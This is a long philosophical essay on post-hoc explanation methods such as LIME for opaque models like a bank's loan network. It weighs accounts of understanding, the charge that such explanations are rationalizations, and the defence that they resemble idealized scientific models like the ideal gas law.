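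He takes the idea of a causal pattern from Potochnik, who relies on James Woodward's theory of causation. On Woodward's theory, X is a cause of Y if intervening on X changes Y across a range of circumstances. An intervention is a change to X that does not also affect Y by some other route. Changing the debt on one application and leaving every other entry alone is an intervention on debt. Comparing customers with large debts to customers with small ones is not, because their incomes differ too. In the three-feature network, intervening on debt affects only applicants with a short job history. The pattern is real but limited to those applicants, and a person who understands it well knows this.

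This intervention changes only the form. An applicant who pays off a debt may have to empty a savings account to do it, and if savings are also an input to the network, the next application will differ in two places. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez criticizes explanation methods that vary one input and hold the rest fixed, because real features influence one another. An applicant can therefore understand exactly how debt affects the network's output and still be wrong about what paying it off would achieve.

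Fleisher sides with those who allow falsehoods, but his condition seems to allow them only in the model that carries the information. If debt has no effect on the network's output, a report that it does can hardly count as information about a causal pattern. On this reading, he is closer to Kvanvig than his agreement with Elgin and Potochnik suggests. His condition also omits justification, though he lists it among the requirements philosophers broadly accept. An applicant who guessed the right explanation and could use it would therefore meet his condition.

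Páez judges understanding by what a person can do with a system. He builds on Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, for whom understanding something means being able to say what would have happened if things had been different and how to bring about a desired change. People can also show understanding by building a simplified model of a system, repairing it, making money from it or gaming it. An advantage of this account is that we can test people's understanding by giving them tasks, instead of guessing what is in their heads. No single task suits everyone, since a developer and a loan applicant need to do different things.

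Kuorikoski and Ylikoski still require the answers to what-if questions to be true. Páez drops this requirement because nobody can verify many of those answers. That is a poor reason when the bank can query the network at will. He concludes that local methods such as LIME do not meet his standard, because they tell users which features mattered for an output but not why those features mattered. He seems to ask for more than his own account requires, since an applicant who learns from a LIME report which change would secure the loan, and makes that change, has used the information successfully.

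### Three hard cases

Suppose an applicant who is asked about the rejection can say only "it was the debt". De Regt describes a similar student, who correctly answers that carbon dioxide causes global warming but has no idea how. On Páez's account, neither of them understands, because they cannot do anything with what they know. This natural conclusion doesn't follow from Fleisher's condition. The applicant fails to meet it, but the condition is only sufficient for understanding, so someone who fails it might still understand. To reach the natural conclusion, Fleisher would have to add that some ability to use what one knows is also necessary, as Alison Hills does when she requires "cognitive control" over the link between a reason and what it explains. The required ability can be modest, since an applicant who can add that the network would have approved the same application with an ordinary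 debt already understands a little.

A false account that predicts well by luck is a harder case, especially for Páez. An analyst who believes that the income-only network uses debt can still predict most of its decisions, as long as income and debt are correlated. By Fleisher's standard, the analyst does not understand the network, because no causal pattern connects debt with the decisions. By Páez's standard, the answer depends on the task. The analyst passes if asked to predict decisions about typical customers, but fails if asked what would happen to an applicant who cleared the debt and kept the same salary. Páez can handle the case, but only by requiring tasks in which income and debt vary independently.

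Even that may not be enough. LIME's equally weighted fit matches the three-feature network's decision on all eight combinations, so a person who believed it could correctly answer every question of the form "would the network approve me if…?" But the network does not add up separate contributions from debt and job history, and the fit's success depends on the bank's cutoff. Suppose the bank starts rejecting only scores above 0.6 instead of 0.5. Without the late payment, the fit gives the applicant 0.55, which would now mean approval, but the network gives 0.7, which would still mean rejection. Páez's account should therefore require success to extend to changes in how people use the system. Woodward's phrase "across a range of circumstances" suggests the same requirement for Fleisher's account, though neither philosopher says how wide the range must be.

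Luck can also produce a true account. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn all the errors in a history book into truths, and he thinks this reader could understand the history. Pritchard, Grimm and Khalifa find that implausible. Fleisher's condition, as it stands, implies that Kvanvig is right. A bank has a practical reason to side with the critics, because a clerk who was right by luck about one application can't be relied on to be right about the next.

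The remaining case is a correct account that nobody can follow. Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argue that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it is. For them, a list of every weight in an image network and the image's pixel values explains why the network labelled the image as it did. Páez replies that nobody could verify such a list, because many different settings of the weights would give equally accurate predictions. That is a mistake, at least for developers, who can read the actual weights from the file even though the training data do not single out one setting.

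His better reply is that the list does not help anyone to understand, a point his account shares with Fleisher's. The list is full of information about causal patterns, but no human can use it. Someone could load the weights into a computer and answer any what-if question by running the network, but we would not normally say that this person understands the network, any more than a person with a calculator understands square roots. The ability to answer such questions has to belong to the person, at least in part, which is why a short, imperfect explanation can give more understanding than a complete one.

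### Understanding the world through a model

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) distinguishes model understanding from phenomenon understanding, which is about the world. For a loan application, the first means understanding why the network rejected the applicant, and the second means understanding why people like the applicant fail to repay their loans. Scientists who train networks on patient records or brain scans mostly want phenomenon understanding. A reader of the bank's letter can easily confuse the two and conclude that debt makes people default, when the letter at best shows that debt made the network reject someone.

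Do we have to understand a model before we can understand the world with it? In 2022, Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argued that for the most part we do not. What usually stands in the way is link uncertainty, which Sullivan defines as a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. (The narrower sense mentioned earlier is Fleisher's.)

Sullivan's first example is a simple model that the economist Thomas Schelling used to study why neighbourhoods are segregated. He ran it with coins on a checkerboard. Two kinds of coin stand for two groups of people, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. After several rounds, the board is segregated. This is a how-possibly explanation, because it shows that mild preferences could produce segregation without any racist institutions. A how-actually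 explanation would identify what did produce segregation in a real city. For that, researchers needed evidence about real people's preferences, which they could not get by tracking every coin or studying the program's code. They found some limited evidence only years later.

Sullivan then compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque. The first classifies photos of moles as cancerous or harmless, and much medical knowledge already links a mole's appearance to cancer. The second, Deep Patient, predicts dozens of illnesses from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that its predictions partly reflect doctors' decisions to order tests. The third predicts sexual orientation from photos on dating sites. Given five photos of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight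 one 91 per cent of the time, and its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also responded to grooming and the conventions of dating photos, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the mole network gives the most understanding of its subject and the orientation network the least, and that opacity cannot explain the difference.

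Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that this works only for a weak notion of understanding. If understanding a phenomenon means having an explanation of it, they argue, then our poor understanding of deep networks limits what we can understand with them. The mole network supports their argument, because doctors already knew that a mole's appearance matters, so that part of the understanding comes from dermatology. The network might have discovered new visual signs of cancer, as Sullivan suggests, but to learn what they are, somebody has to find out what the network responds to. Sullivan partly concedes this by relying on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, to check that a network is not using an irrelevant background. In a later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan also accepts that a model's internal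 workings need to be more transparent when mistakes would be more serious.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that scientists with an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it still cannot infer how the phenomenon itself works. Scientists check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check involves the structure of the phenomenon, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organization, so improving the checks does not help.

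For example, networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays did well on test images, and saliency maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers radiographers place on an X-ray to show left and right. The markers were informative only because the images of sick and healthy patients came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The saliency maps were faithful, but they did not show whether a highlighted feature was a sign of disease. Researchers could tell because they knew what radiologists look for.

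Testing at new hospitals exposed that error, but it would not expose a false clue that works everywhere. Oh and Jin suggest that the patient's position during the X-ray may be such a clue, since it was related to the diagnosis in the same way in both of the study's datasets. If sick patients always lie one way and healthy patients another, a network that relies on posture and one that relies on the lungs will make the same predictions, and ordinary testing cannot tell them apart. An X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would distinguish them. By assumption no such patient turns up, so someone has to create the case deliberately, and to do that they must already have some idea which parts of the image reflect disease and which reflect posture.

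Oh and Jin's last case is a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. Two such models could compute the same outputs by different steps, with only one model matching the steps in nature. A scientist who had the matching model would believe something true about nature, but only by luck, because the other model would have passed the same checks. The case proves less than Oh and Jin claim, because they count counterfactual organization as part of structure. A model that was right about every input, including deliberately altered ones, would correctly predict what would happen if those inputs changed. By Woodward's standard, that is explanatory even if the mechanism stays hidden. In practice, scientists cannot establish complete agreement from the data they have, so they still need outside evidence. Oh and Jin allow that, with such evidence, an explanation of a model can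 supply hypotheses worth testing.

None of this prevents the applicant from understanding the network's decision, because there the network is the phenomenon to be understood. The bank can also create an unusual case much more easily than a radiologist can, since it only has to type a large debt and a high income into the form.

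## The charge that explanations are rationalizations

The most serious charge against explanation models is that they produce rationalizations, and the bank's ability to test its network matters here too. The word usually describes people who explain an action with plausible reasons that did not lead them to do it.

### Rationalization in people

In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported an experiment disguised as a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position. When asked whether position could have played a part, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson think that the shoppers judged what would be a plausible reason for liking a pair of stockings, such as the knit,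 rather than remembering how they had chosen.

Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have wrongly used the experiment to discredit introspection, because they expected people to introspect the causes of a decision process instead of the process itself. But even if introspection is reliable, the knit cannot explain why anyone preferred one pair to three identical ones.

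The shoppers gave their reasons after the choice, the reasons were false, and the shoppers would probably have given the same reasons no matter what had caused the choice. Discussions of explanation models often conflate these three features, but each can occur without the others.

Giving an explanation after a decision is harmless in itself. A pathologist establishes the cause of a death after it happens, and a bank that uses a simple scoring formula still explains its decision to the applicant afterwards. The real advantage of interpretable models is that the formula behind the explanation also makes the decision, not that the formula is fixed in advance, as Babic and colleagues suggest.

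An explanation can be false without being a rationalization, as when a detective follows the evidence to the wrong suspect.

The lack of a causal tie is harder to identify. If a bank says that debt caused a rejection when debt had nothing to do with it, the explanation is false. A separate problem is that an explanation may not depend on what caused the decision, though it can still be true by luck. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study in which people read a woman's job application and judged her. The experimenters varied five details, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The readers' reports of how these details affected their judgment of her intelligence had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects. But outsiders who knew only what kinds of details the application contained did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. The readers' reports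 of how the details affected their liking for the woman were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.31.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that the readers, like the outsiders, relied on common beliefs about what makes someone seem intelligent, and that these beliefs happened to be right. Critics have disputed the statistics, but the comparison is a useful test. An explanation shows insight into a decision only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The bank's letter might fail this test even if it is true, since anyone might guess that a bank had rejected a loan application because of debt.

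### Rudin's two arguments

Rudin claims that explanations "must be wrong" because a perfect explanation model would make the black box unnecessary. Since the bank keeps its black box, the explanation model must differ from it somewhere. Rudin adds that an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so people cannot trust its explanations and therefore cannot trust the black box.

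The argument works for an explanation model meant to cover every input, but each of LIME's linear models covers only one applicant and similar cases. In the three-feature example, the linear model fitted to the four nearest cases matched the network's score on all four, and the bank would still need the network for everybody else. So each explanation model must be wrong somewhere, but possibly only about people nobody applies it to.

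An explanation can also be accurate but incomplete. Rudin treats this as a separate problem and illustrates it with a photo of a husky. The saliency map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps may correctly show which pixels influenced the network, but they don't help anyone understand why it chose one label over the other.

The figure of 10 per cent is misleading too. The bank has both models' outputs, so it can see when they disagree about an applicant and withhold the explanation. The errors it cannot see are in cases where the models agree. Suppose that the network uses only income, the explanation model uses only debt, and the bank has 1,000 past applicants:

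| Income | Debt | Applicants | Network | Explanation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | large | 450 | reject | reject |
| low | ordinary | 50 | reject | approve |
| high | large | 50 | approve | reject |
| high | ordinary | 450 | approve | approve |

The two models agree about 900 applicants, or 90 per cent. But all 450 people whom both models reject get the wrong reason, and withholding the explanation in the 100 cases where the models disagree does not help those 450.

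People who distrust the explanations can still trust the black box. Babic and colleagues point out that many doctors prescribe drugs without knowing much about the trials behind them, because they know that regulators and other experts have examined the drugs. Similarly, a bank can test its network by comparing the predictions with what borrowers later repaid.

The table also illustrates Rudin's second and better argument, that an explanation model can match a black box's outputs while using different features. In the COMPAS example, the explanation model uses race, although the black box may use only age and criminal history. The argument does not depend on the models disagreeing. Without the 100 exceptional applicants, the two models in the table would agree on every applicant, and the reason given would be just as wrong.

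Rudin therefore proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. In the table, the network usually rejects people with large debts, but not because of their debts. These names suit ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which relied on the scores of real defendants because the model was secret. They suit LIME less well, because LIME varies income and debt independently, so it would give debt no weight.

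### Ersatz understanding and insincerity

Babic and colleagues write that the reasons in post-hoc explanations are not necessarily the actual reasons for a prediction "or related causally to them". They conclude that such explanations are "fool's gold", unlikely to produce more than ersatz understanding. The false impression of understanding is the more serious part of the charge, since an uninformative explanation that nobody believed would do little harm. Babic and colleagues add that people tend to form a misleading story by combining an explanation with what they already believe.

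The argument moves from "not necessarily" to "unlikely" without enough support. A witness's testimony is not necessarily true either, but that doesn't make it unlikely to be true. Experiments are needed to find out how often explanation models cite the wrong features, and the answer may differ between methods.

Babic and Cohen (2023) make the causal charge most fully in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, where they call explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design". They imagine a judge who refuses a prisoner parole. When the prisoner asks the judge's clerk why, the clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the missing diploma as the reason. But the pattern may be a coincidence. The successful prisoners might also all have worn blue T-shirts, and according to Babic and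 Cohen, an explanation algorithm could not determine which pattern mattered.

That is true of the clerk, who has only the records. But if the clerk could resubmit the same file, once with a diploma added and once with a different shirt, and the judge didn't remember the earlier versions, the clerk could find out which change affected the decision. LIME tests the network this way, so it can distinguish the diploma's effect from the T-shirt's as long as both are on its list of features.

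Babic and Cohen also find it insincere that LIME gives different people different explanations. They compare it to someone who turns a man down after a date, saying they never date men under six feet, and a month later is seeing a man of 5′8″. But that person is insincere because they stated a general rule and then broke it. In the three-feature network, debt affects an applicant with a short job history but not one with a long job history, so the bank can truthfully give them different reasons. The bank would be insincere only if it told the first applicant that it rejects everybody with large debts.

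Babic and Cohen use a fictional law school to show how treating a local explanation as a rule can mislead people. The school uses a neural network to admit students based on a test score and a grade average, and a linear model approximates the network well for typical applicants. A student with a very high test score of 175 who relied on the linear model would think a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, but the network requires 3.4. Babic and Cohen acknowledge that LIME would fit a new linear model for this student.

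The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whom Babic and Cohen discuss, doubts that sincerity is necessary. On Hadfield's view, a bank that rejects an applicant may give any legitimate reason that is consistent with the data, such as a low credit score, even if something else led to the rejection. Babic and Cohen reply that people who ask for a reason want the one that actually moved the decision-maker. A reason that meets Hadfield's standard may show that the rejection was justifiable without explaining why it happened. It also would not satisfy the CFPB, which requires US lenders to give the factors they actually used.

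### Fleisher's version of the argument

Fleisher sets out what he considers the best version of the rationalization objection:

- **P1.** An explanation model does not compute the same function as the black box.
- **P2.** An explanation model is an imperfectly accurate, and so imperfectly faithful, representation of the black box.
- **P3.** An explanation with both of these shortcomings probably does not give a significant degree of understanding.
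- **C.** So explanation models do not give a significant degree of understanding.

The conclusion is deliberately weaker than the charge of ersatz understanding, because it does not imply that anyone is under an illusion. It is still too strong, since P3 contains the word "probably" and the conclusion does not. The premises show at most that explanation models probably fail. Fleisher accepts P1 and P2 but rejects P3, because he thinks explanation models resemble idealized models in science.

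P1 is ambiguous. In mathematics, a function is just a pairing of inputs with outputs, and different procedures can compute the same function. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time gives 5,050, and so does multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. P1 is about functions, but Fleisher writes in his introduction that the two models compute very different algorithms, which are procedures.

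If P1 is about functions, it adds little to P2, because two models that compute different functions must give different outputs for some input. If it is about procedures, it is a separate claim, true of LIME and closer to what the critics have in mind. But a different procedure does not make every explanation wrong. Someone who learns from the adult's formula that the sum would be 5,151 if the list went up to 101 has learned something true about the child's answer too, and would be wrong only about how the child got it.

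P2 can be true of an explanation model as a whole even if the model is right about the decision the applicant asked about. Fleisher allows that a LIME model can match the black box perfectly near the original input, so P2 must concern the full range of inputs. In the three-feature example, the model fitted to the four nearest cases is wrong about some more distant ones but right about the effect of clearing the debt. The model fitted to all eight cases gets every verdict right but assigns debt only half its actual effect. Whether a model matches the black box's verdicts on other inputs therefore does not determine whether it explains this decision correctly.

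Oh and Jin use "faithful" to mean reporting the right features. P2 would be a more damaging charge if "faithful" had that meaning there, but Fleisher supports P2 by pointing to differences in output, which would not establish that version.

P3 is about what is likely, so a few successful explanations do not refute it. A stranger who guesses somebody's PIN will probably be wrong, and one lucky guess doesn't change that. Fleisher says he will show that some uses of explanation models can be expected to give significant understanding, but to refute P3 he has to show either that most uses do or that the two shortcomings do not make failure likely. His comparison with science is better suited to showing the second. Even if P3 is true of explanations in general, it may be a poor guide to one that somebody has checked. If the bank has rescored the application with an ordinary debt and the network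 approved it, the failure rate of other explanations hardly matters.

The argument also leaves out the critics' causal point: none of Fleisher's premises mentions causes, although he quotes the passage where Babic and colleagues make the point. If the 100 exceptional applicants are removed from the table of income and debt, the explanation model agrees with the network about every remaining customer. Both models also work in the same way, by comparing one number with a limit. There is then no mismatch of the kind that P1 and P2 describe, but the explanation is still wrong.

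To include the causal point, the argument would need a premise, for example that a method that fits a black box's outputs can pick features that made no difference to the decision, and that its users often cannot tell when it has. Rejecting P3 does not answer that premise. Fleisher comes close to the problem at the end of his paper, where he asks how we can know that explanation models are not just-so stories. He answers that we should judge them as we judge scientific models, by criteria such as how well they predict and fit the evidence. That standard is reasonable, but the debt-only model would meet it until somebody tested an application with a low income and a small debt.

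### What LIME gains by testing the network

Someone making excuses looks for a reason that sounds right, whereas LIME runs tests on the network. It is more like the psychologists in the stocking experiment than the shoppers. The psychologists could not see into anyone's mind, but they discovered the effect of a stocking's position from the shoppers' choices.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) nevertheless applies the term "Post-Hoc Rationalisation" to any explanation that comes from a separate system, or from a system that observes a black box and has no more information than another observer might have. By this definition, every LIME explanation is a rationalization, however accurate it is. But the definition covers both observers who guess and those who run experiments, and experiments can reveal things that an observer would not guess. Fleisher recalls a classifier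 that distinguished photos of wolves from huskies. An outsider would probably have guessed that it used the animals' faces, but LIME showed that it used the snow in the background.

Unlike an excuse, a LIME explanation is causally tied to what it explains, because LIME tests the network. If the network had used other features, it would have scored the altered copies of the input differently, and LIME's weights would have been different too. The weight of a feature that the network ignores approaches zero as the number of copies grows, so the critics are wrong about LIME when they claim, in Hatherley and colleagues' summary, that any match between a post-hoc explanation and a black box's reasoning is "merely a matter of chance".

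This causal tie does not guarantee that the explanation is true, because a badly designed experiment can still mislead. LIME cannot identify a feature that the user left off the list, and a poorly chosen neighbourhood can halve the apparent effect of debt. Even accurate weights don't describe the steps the network took to reach its score. Testing the network also doesn't stop an organization from choosing an explanation model that makes a biased system look fair, a practice critics call fairwashing.

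Hatherley and colleagues also defend post-hoc explanations by pointing out that human experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their judgments, and that we rely on those experts anyway. The stocking experiment supports the first point. But the mismatch is a reason to be more careful with experts' explanations, and it doesn't justify being less careful with LIME's. We can also trust an expert's judgment because of a good track record without believing the expert's explanation of how they reached it.

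*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* concludes that people cannot properly contest a decision on the basis of a post-hoc explanation. But an applicant who suspects that the bank has given the wrong reason can still ask it to rescore the application with an ordinary amount of debt. Babic and colleagues similarly recommend letting people in medicine request a model's outputs for altered inputs. LIME runs the same kind of test thousands of times, so these critics can hardly object to the testing. They must be objecting to the linear model that LIME fits to the results, and to what people conclude from it.

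## The reply from idealized models in science

Fleisher defends LIME by arguing that its linear models are what philosophers call idealizations, meaning deliberate misrepresentations that serve a model's purpose. Scientists often idealize, for example by treating planets as points or surfaces as frictionless. Similarly, LIME's designers chose linear models because people can read them, even though a linear model misdescribes any network that does more than add up its inputs.

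### What counts as an idealization

Suppose a physicist calculates how long a stone takes to fall 20 metres. She ignores its colour, which is an omission. She rounds the acceleration due to gravity from 9.81 to 9.8 m/s², which is an approximation. She also assumes that the stone falls through empty space. This is an idealization because she knows it is false but assumes it anyway, since air resistance would complicate the calculation and hardly change the answer. If she misreads the height as 30 metres, she has made an error.

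Omission and idealization can be hard to tell apart. The physicist's equation has no term for air, which could mean either that she left the air out or that she assumed there was none. Fleisher mentions the distinction but thinks his argument does not depend on it. The distinction does matter to people who read LIME reports, though. A bank that lists the three largest factors in a rejection and says there were others has only left something out, but an applicant who thinks the list is complete believes something false.

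### A gas and a colony of bats

The most common example of an idealization is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

In the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its absolute temperature and R a constant. The law belongs to a model in which molecules are perfectly elastic spheres that take up no space and do not attract one another. No real molecules are like that, but the law works well for a thin, warm gas, whose molecules are far apart. It fails when the gas is dense or close to turning liquid.

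The van der Waals equation corrects both false assumptions:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here *a* reflects how strongly the molecules attract each other and *b* how much space they take up. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 0.981. If we squeeze the same gas into half a litre, the ideal gas law gives 49.3 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation 39.5, which is much closer to the real pressure. When *a* and *b* are both zero, the van der Waals equation becomes the ideal gas law, so a physicist can calculate how much error the false assumptions cause in any given case.

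The assumption that molecules do not attract one another is false, but it conveys the truth that attraction makes almost no difference to the pressure in the large container. People can also use the law to answer what-if questions. For example, they can work out that raising the container's absolute temperature by 10 per cent raises the pressure by about 10 per cent.

Fleisher takes a more extreme example from Potochnik. Vampire bats need to feed every night, and when one fails to find a meal, others regurgitate some of the blood they have drunk for it. Natural selection seems to work against giving food away. In 1984, Wilkinson showed how the habit could evolve by modelling it as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to help each other, and each gains more in any single round by refusing.

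Suppose a bat loses 1 point by giving blood and gains 4 by receiving it. If both bats help, each gains 3 points. A cheat that takes blood without giving any gains 4, and its partner loses 1. But the partner may play tit-for-tat, which means helping in the first round and then copying the other bat's previous move. Against such a partner, a bat that always cheats gains 4 points in the first round and nothing afterwards. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat bats gain 30 points each.

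The model assumes that bats always interact in pairs, that the population is infinite and that bats reproduce asexually. In a small colony, bad luck could kill the bats that share, and with sexual reproduction their young might not inherit the habit. Assuming an infinite, asexual population removes both complications, so a more successful strategy always becomes more common. Attraction between molecules has almost no effect on the pressure of a thin gas, but chance and sexual reproduction make a real difference to how bats evolve. The modeller leaves them out because they would obscure the effect of returning favours, and Potochnik argues that the model could not display this effect otherwise.

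### The argument from analogy

P3, the disputed premise in the rationalization argument, holds that an explanation model probably gives little understanding if it computes a different function from the black box and matches it imperfectly. Fleisher's case against P3 has four steps:

1. Idealized scientific models work differently from the things they represent and represent them imperfectly, but they can still give significant understanding.
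2. When LIME works well, its linear models misrepresent the black box in relevantly the same way.
3. So an explanation model with both shortcomings can give significant understanding.
4. So P3 is false.

Oh and Jin report that philosophers disagree about what idealizations are but agree that accuracy alone does not determine their value.

P3 concerns only what is probable, so the move from the third step to the fourth is weaker. The ideal gas law is a famous success, but scientists have discarded many other models that also worked differently from their targets and predicted imperfectly. Still, good and bad models share these shortcomings, so a critic needs some other reason to expect LIME to fail. This weakens P3 considerably, although it gives no reason to trust a particular LIME report.

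The reply depends mostly on its second step. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that science does not demand strict truth, but wants to separate idealizations from deceptive explanations. Fleisher offers three signs that a misrepresentation is an idealization: it simplifies the model, marks irrelevant features, and focuses attention on one causal pattern. He treats these signs as fallible evidence, to weigh alongside ordinary signs of success such as accurate predictions.

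### Simplification

The ideal gas law is easier to use than the van der Waals equation. Sometimes scientists have to simplify, because nobody could follow a model of the economy that included everything that contributes to a recession. LIME likewise replaces the network with an equation simple enough to work out on paper, and the user can present the result as a bar chart.

But it is trivial to invent a simple, false model of the bank's network, such as "The network rejects everyone whose surname begins with a vowel." Fleisher concedes this, but replies that simplicity counts only if the model also succeeds in other ways.

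Even with that condition, simplicity is poor evidence of idealization in LIME's case. To be useful evidence, simplicity has to be more common among idealizations than among errors, but LIME's complexity limit makes it produce a short linear model for every input, however badly that model fits. Shortness makes a LIME report easier to use, but it doesn't help distinguish good reports from bad ones.

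### Marking what is irrelevant

The ideal gas law treats the attraction between molecules as zero. Anyone who knows some physics can see that this is false, and that attraction hardly matters in the cases the law is meant for. Philosophers call this flagging. Fleisher thinks LIME does something similar when it greys out the parts of a photo that had little influence on the label. Greying them out falsely implies that they had no influence, since the network did process them, but it shows the user that they made no important difference. If LIME greys out the animal in a photo that the network labelled "wolf", developers can see that something is wrong.

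But the physicist already knows that the attraction is not zero, while LIME's user learns from LIME which features to treat as irrelevant. Knoks and Raleigh describe the general problem in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*. Scientists choose what their models leave out, so they have a reasonable idea of when those omissions might matter. Nobody knows how a deep network turns its input into its output, so we can't say how the linear model simplifies it.

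Fleisher answers a related objection, that LIME has no parallel to two features of the ideal gas case: attraction between molecules can take any value down to zero, and physicists can derive the ideal gas law from a more accurate equation. He replies that flagging does not require these features, since Strevens gives examples of flagging without them. This does not answer Knoks and Raleigh's concern about what the user knows, because a flag works only if the reader recognizes that the zero is not literally true.

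The reader of a LIME report also cannot tell why a feature is missing. The network may not use the feature, or LIME may have dropped it to keep the list short because its effect was modest. The feature may also have large effects that cancel out, as when the network penalizes applicants who have exactly one of two problems.

A better reply is to treat the feature's omission as a prediction and test it. If LIME greys out the wolf, developers can replace the wolf with a husky, keep the snow and see whether the label changes. If the label stays the same, they have good evidence that the animal made no difference in that photo. Knoks and Raleigh side with Fleisher on the question of principle but want a principled way to tell useful simplifications from oversimplifications. Tests like this can do that for one feature at a time. Until someone runs such a test, a zero in a LIME report is a hypothesis,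 and the reader should not rely on it as a physicist relies on the zero in the gas law.

### Focus on one pattern

The bat model leaves out real influences on evolution to isolate the effect of returning favours. Fleisher argues that LIME does the same by concentrating on inputs similar to the original. It may treat a feature as unimportant even though a large enough change to that feature would alter the output. He thinks this suits LIME's users, because they are more likely to make small changes. A loan applicant, for example, would find it more useful to learn that a slightly higher income would secure the loan than to learn the effect of a very large change in existing debts.

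However, testing only small changes can miss the actual reason for a decision. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter 2018) adapts an example from Tim Miller about someone who believes that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. Hearing that it has only three wings would not change this person's mind, since it could have lost one, but hearing that it has two might, since it could be a fly. Someone who tested only the smaller change would conclude that wings do not matter. Similarly, if a network rejects everyone who owes more than $32,000, an applicant who owes $60,000 and tests only small changes would wrongly conclude that debt makes no difference.

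LIME does not always concentrate on small changes, because its default neighbourhood for tabular data is wide. Its explanations also depend on what replaces a feature that is switched off. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a loan model cannot score an applicant without a salary, so the user must substitute another salary, and it is unclear which one. With images, replacing regions with grey makes it seem that grey pixels have no effect, while comparing a photo with a blurred copy makes it seem that the network uses only fine texture, not colour.

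Scientists also have to choose what to focus on, so LIME is not flawed merely because its user makes a choice. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, Fleisher's conference abstract summarizing his view, notes that the right idealization depends on the audience. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) likewise concludes that different kinds of explanation suit different goals. An applicant who wonders what would have happened with an ordinary amount of debt needs an explanation that uses that amount as the comparison. A developer who wants to know how the network treats applicants in general needs a wider neighbourhood.

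This reply works only if the person running LIME knows what the reader wants to find out, and the reader knows which comparison LIME made. Biologists who use the bat model choose which pattern to study and state their assumptions. But when a bank leaves LIME on its default settings, the software's developers choose which question the applicant's explanation answers.

Like Schelling's checkerboard, the bat model gives only a how-possibly explanation, but the applicant wants the actual reason for the rejection. LIME has an advantage here because it fits its model to the network's scores, whereas the bat model gets its pattern from assumptions about an imaginary population.

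### The opposite lesson from the same comparison

Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare explanation models to scientific models, but they see the resemblance as a reason for caution. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most engineering, but GPS would be too inaccurate without corrections from general relativity. Engineers can use Newton's theory safely because they know where it fails, whereas people who receive a LIME explanation usually don't know where its linear model fails.

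They describe the problem in the philosopher Mary Hesse's terms. A model's positive analogies are the properties we know it shares with its target, its negative analogies are those we know it does not share, and its neutral analogies are those we are unsure about. In the three-feature loan example, the bank knows that the fit to the four nearest cases correctly predicts the effect of clearing the debt, so that is a positive analogy. The fit did not use any case with two changes, so its predictions about those cases are neutral until somebody checks them. An applicant who sees only the weights cannot tell which predictions are positive analogies and which are neutral, and may trust them all equally.

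Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that local approximations can be very useful to experts who know their limits, but their value to the people affected by decisions is "highly questionable". They would rather give those people contrastive explanations, such as "with a debt of $30,000, you would have got the loan". The bank can get this answer directly from the network, so it does not depend on how well a linear model fits. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that a single alternative may not address what the applicant wants to know.

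Fleisher agrees that contrastive explanations are promising, but answers the rest of Mittelstadt and colleagues' criticism only in a footnote, which says that Strevens, Elgin and Potochnik have shown such worries about scientific models to be misplaced. This does not address their objection, which is to giving a model to someone who does not know its range. Strevens, Elgin and Potochnik explain how a false model can give understanding, and Mittelstadt and colleagues do not deny that it can. They accept that a person who knows a model's range can use it to answer what-if questions, and that it may then provide more information than an explanation of a single decision.

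When Fleisher explains why the ideal gas law remains useful, he himself mentions that physicists understand its limits well. The two positions are therefore compatible, and Oh effectively combines them by defending approximate explanations, provided that their limits are stated and researchers test them rigorously. For a loan applicant, stating the limits might take one extra sentence in the letter, such as "These figures apply only if you change one thing at a time."

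### Just-so stories

One worry is that explanation models are no better than just-so stories, which are plausible but untested accounts of how something came about. Fleisher replies that we should judge explanation models as we judge scientific models. Scientists can understand bat evolution, subatomic particles and climate change only through models, so they are in much the same position as people who use LIME. Besides fit and prediction, they look for explanatory power and theoretical virtues such as simplicity. Fleisher (2023) applies this account to methods that disagree with one another.

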